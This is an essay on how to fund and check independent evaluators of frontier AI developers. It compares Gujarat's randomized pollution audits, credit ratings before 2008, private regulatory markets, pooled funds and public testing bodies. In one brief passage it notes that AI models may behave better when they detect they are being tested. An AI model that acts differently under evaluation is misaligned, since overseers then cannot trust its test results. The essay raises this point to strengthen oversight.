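The best evidence on these reforms comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state's pollution control board. Auditors needed recertification every two years and could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

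Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all thought the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently never took the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different system, which they designed with the board. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the plants at random for the new system and let the others go on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

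1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, using money raised for the study.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

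Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings.

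Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system made such false readings about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This may be the most useful finding for AI, because it suggests that a regulator can't solve the problem just by licensing people of good character.

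The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, a research centre that Duflo co-founded, puts the cut in emissions at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extreme readings account for some of this, and when the researchers capped them, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Accurate reports probably had most effect at those plants because the board was more likely to act on very high readings. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

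Duflo and colleagues could not test the four parts of the reform separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But the parts depend on one another. For example, an auditor with a fixed fee still has reason to please a plant that can replace it, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

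In 2015 the board extended random assignment to the whole state. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. The plants pay a fixed price.

### What does not carry over to AI

AI evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure most dangers, whereas a pollution reading has an agreed unit and a legal limit, and another team can repeat it. Two honest teams testing the same model might get different results because one was better at drawing out its abilities. A regulator that treated every difference as a lie would punish good evaluators.

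AI also has far fewer audits and auditors than Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms. An auditor there who lied about one reading at each of ten plants had roughly an 89% chance that a back-check would cover at least one of them. At the same rate of checking, an AI evaluator who slants one report a year would have only a 20% chance of having it checked. Back-checks in AI would therefore have to cover a larger share of reports. Random assignment also makes less difference when only two or three organisations can do the work.

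An auditor in Gujarat needed about a day per visit, whereas an AI evaluator may spend weeks learning how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year when they need a long time to learn how a firm works. Doing this with AI evaluators would save time, but it would also give them longer to become friends with the developer's staff.

AI models may also behave better when they detect a test. Gujarat had a cruder version of this problem. Plant operators knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their pollution controls for the day. Surprise visits helped there, but a model may detect a test even if its developer gets no notice.

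Finally, Gujarat's board could close a plant, but no American regulator can yet take similar action against a developer over a bad evaluation. More honest reports therefore might not make models safer.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies had a conflict of interest much like the Gujarati auditors', with far more expensive results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid agencies to rate how safe they were. If an agency's analyst refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor, as Scholl describes. An agency that refused would have lost business at once, whereas the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

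Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that found signs of this pressure. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged these packages more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

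Government recognition and valuable reputations did not keep the credit rating agencies honest, so a state licence or a good reputation may not keep AI evaluators honest either. The comparison is unfair to METR in one respect, because METR does not earn money from each favourable report. But mistakes are harder to detect in AI evaluation than in credit rating. Borrowers eventually default, which shows everyone that a rating was wrong. If a test misses a small chance of catastrophe, the model will probably cause no catastrophe, and nobody will ever learn of the mistake.

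In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate these packages, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators never adopted the idea. Three years later, Duflo and colleagues reported that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. Industries that pay for their own audits evidently like this arrangement and have been able to keep it.

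### Letting the developer choose and pay

The current arrangement is quick and needs no new law. It also makes developers more willing to cooperate, because they can pick people they trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends several safeguards for it. Payment should not depend on the audit's result, lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and people who move between auditors and developers should wait before working on matters involving their former employer. An auditor should also not rely too heavily on one client. Other professions often become concerned when a single client provides 10% or 15% of annual fees, though AI auditors may need a higher threshold because they have so few clients.

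Consulting creates a further conflict of interest. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from consulting for Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluators would come from Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Nobody has shown that the deal affected Accenture's work, but NPR found that neither company acknowledged the possible conflict in its press release.

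Brundage and colleagues don't think these safeguards are enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on favourable findings. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI announced that autumn still let the developers choose their evaluators.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, one of California's four advisers, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market in regulation. Under the model in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a government decides what outcomes it wants and requires developers to buy regulatory services from a private regulator of their choice. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, checks whether the developer obeys them, and can impose fines. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), explains that the government would license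 several private regulators, each of which would have to achieve the required outcomes to keep its licence. The regulators would not compete on quality, so they would have to compete on matters such as price, speed and convenience.

Supporters hope competition will produce better methods than a government agency would invent. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on the idea, expects AI agents to let small teams do far more of this work than they can now.

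Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's SB 813, wants a voluntary system in which developers submit to checks by licensed organisations and gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity" in return, as described in its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom argues that most regulators lack the expertise to oversee AI and that companies don't have enough incentive to serve the public. It says in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that philanthropists fund its work and that it refuses corporate donations. Fathom also reported that a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft bill in June 2026 that names independent verification organisations.

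Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, used that summer's incidents to make their case. They wrote that the public knew about the hacking failures only because the companies chose to disclose them (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). This is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face was the first to report the attack on itself, but outsiders did depend on OpenAI to learn whose agents were responsible. An independent organisation with access to OpenAI's records might have found the warning signs in May and June.

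Scholl thinks such a market would repeat the history of the rating agencies. Developers would look for the fastest, cheapest and least demanding organisation, and the other organisations would have to follow. Some customers might prefer a lenient organisation because they wouldn't bear all the losses from a disaster. Hadfield and Clark would give private regulators the power to fine, but he notes that Fathom's version lacks it. Assigning organisations at random would stop developers from shopping around, but he argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests.

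The objection is strongest for rare dangers. A government could judge private regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes and revoke the licences of those with bad records. Engineered pandemics are too rare to judge regulators this way, so a lax one might keep its licence for 20 years because nothing terrible had happened.

However, Scholl may be too pessimistic about combining assignment with competition. Gujarat's auditors did not choose their plants, but the more accurate auditors earned more. A government could similarly give more assignments to evaluators that did well in back-checks, so that they compete on accuracy. This would require good back-checks, but an honest market for evaluators would require them too.

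### A pooled fund or a levy

In a pooled fund, several developers pay in and someone else decides which evaluator gets the money. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large listed companies pay for financial audits. Five contributors would supply between $50 million and $250 million, a large sum for such a small field.

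The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint nonprofit, would raise the initial funding. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would then run the fund and select and pay the assessors. It would rotate assessors who worked with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference.

Paying evaluators from a shared fund would end their financial dependence on the developers they test, but the fund would still depend on developers as a group. If five companies supplied all the money and could leave at any time, the fund would have a reason to avoid evaluators whom all five disliked. A company might welcome criticism of a rival, but none of the five would welcome a finding that the whole industry should slow down.

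A compulsory levy would deal with the threat to leave. The law could set the rate, and a regulator could appoint the fund's board. A levy alone would not give the evaluator access, so the same law would have to require it. Brundage and colleagues mention levies among several alternatives, but they recommend more research before anyone picks a system because there is so little evidence apart from experiments like Gujarat's.

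They also see promise in letting insurers pay the evaluators, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But some insurers are moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a catastrophe has no financial reason to find out how likely it is.

### Evaluation by public bodies

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to check. Aviation officials, for instance, help to design the tests, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and officials only assess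 the auditors.

Advanced AI looks more like aviation on these measures. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private evaluators could do simpler tests that need only a model's answers, and could review companies' security and management under public oversight. The paper describes what governments do but does not measure whether it works. The Federal Aviation Administration's experience with the 737 MAX shows that extensive formal government involvement can still leave officials dependent on the company they oversee.

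Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators should eventually use independent tests to decide whether a high-risk model can be released. Companies that refused oversight could lose access to the large numbers of advanced chips they need. Evaluations would then have serious consequences, so it would be very important for the government's testers to be right.

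Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors for most of the work. They can pay more than the government and grow faster, and a government that did all the testing itself could more easily use an investigation to punish a political enemy. Several of the colleagues work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or Fathom, so they have an interest in a larger role for private auditors. The worry about political misuse is still reasonable, especially when staff at the American testing centre may have to report to the White House.

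| | Developer chooses and pays | Licensed private regulators | Pooled fund or levy | Public evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The fund | The government |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer | Developers jointly | Taxpayers, or developers through fees set by law |
| Who checks the evaluator? | Nobody routinely | The government, by looking at outcomes | The fund or a regulator | Legislators, courts and public auditors |
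| What is most likely to go wrong? | The evaluator shades its report to keep the client | Evaluators compete to be lenient | The fund favours the industry as a whole | Officials lack skills or give in to political pressure |

A government could combine parts of these designs by licensing private evaluators, assigning them to developers, paying them from a levy and using its own staff for back-checks. California's advisers have suggested the first two steps, but would still have developers pay the evaluators.

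### The staff needed for back-checks

A back-check needs far fewer people than a full public testing programme. Suppose evaluators submit 20 reports a year and a regulator repeats the main tests in eight of them. If four people spend a month on each, the work takes 32 months of staff time a year, or fewer than three full-time jobs. Stein and colleagues' rough first estimate is that public bodies auditing advanced AI directly might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union.

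No three people know enough about virology, hacking and deceptive models to do all the back-checks. A regulator might need 20 or 30 specialists. Many would be busy with back-checks for only part of the year, and the regulator could have them develop better tests the rest of the time. Long embedded assessments, such as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research, would be much harder to repeat.

The regulator would also need the same model that the evaluator tested. Developers change their models often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A law on back-checks should therefore make developers keep the tested version and its records for a fixed period, and should give the second team the same access as the first.

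Researchers also need to find out how often honest evaluators disagree. The same paper recommends measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until researchers have measured this, it would be safer to treat a failed back-check as a reason to investigate an evaluator than as proof that it lied.

Brundage and colleagues would give the job of supervising evaluators to a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron's collapse. The board is a private nonprofit that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine them, and a federal regulator supervises it. An AI version could pay more than the civil service and still have legal authority over evaluators. Under their proposal, several governments would appoint its board members, and many seats would go to people from outside both AI development and auditing.

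### The government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest staff of technical testers in government. Brundage and colleagues report that it had over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo had 15 to 20. The institute could probably carry out back-checks now if the law allowed it. But it has no legal right to see a model, so a developer that disliked its back-checks could stop cooperating.

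The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has far fewer resources. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, less than METR received in contributions that year. The centre has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 under voluntary agreements that give it access to models before and after release. It is part of NIST, which has long experience of measurement, so it would be a sensible choice to run back-checks if it had the money and legal power.

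The EU AI Office already has the legal power. It had about 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office covers the whole AI Act, not only the most advanced models. METR already gives the office technical help, but if it rechecked another evaluator's work at a company with which it also had an agreement, the check would not be very independent. The office therefore needs some testers of its own, even if contractors do most of the testing.

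All three bodies have to recruit from the same small group of people as the developers. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year, which is very high for the civil service but well below what a leading developer pays. Good access and interesting work can make up for some of the difference. Long contracts would also help, as would a rule that makes employees wait before joining a company whose models they have tested, though a strict rule could put people off applying.

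### Research paid for jointly

The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included the British and Canadian governments, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic organisation), Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The fund then had about £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI.

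The grants give academics money and computing power that few universities could offer, and a public body manages the programme. Companies might have paid for some of this research anyway, but they would probably have chosen topics closer to their products and kept more of the results to themselves. The grants also build up a group of experts who don't work for a developer and whom a regulator could later hire or consult.

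The danger is capture, in which funders gradually steer a public body towards their own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI help to pay for a programme run by the same institute that tests their models. OpenAI's £5.6 million equals about 8% of the institute's annual funding, just below the level at which other professions start to worry about dependence on one client. The money also goes to researchers, not to the institute's testers. By the same measure, the new British biosecurity lab is much more worrying, since OpenAI and Anthropic may supply two-thirds of its money.

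The companies probably influence the institute more by controlling access to their models than by giving it money. The institute could manage without OpenAI's contribution, but it could not test an unreleased OpenAI model without OpenAI's permission. The joint fund gives officials one more reason to stay on good terms with companies whose cooperation they already need.

The government could reduce the risk fairly cheaply. It could require companies to commit their money several years in advance, so that none could cut it off after a bad report. It could also keep the staff who raise money from companies separate from those who test models, and publish the terms of every contribution. The institute could still accept help that it finds useful.

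A compulsory fee would go further. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and they cannot withhold payment because they dislike an inspection. Stein and colleagues recommend a mixture of public money and industry fees for AI testing. But companies can gain influence over compulsory fees too. American drug companies pay fees that help fund the review of new medicines, and every five years they negotiate with the Food and Drug Administration over the size of the fees and the speed of the reviews. Legislators who want developers to pay for AI testing should set the fee themselves and leave the testing schedule to the regulator.
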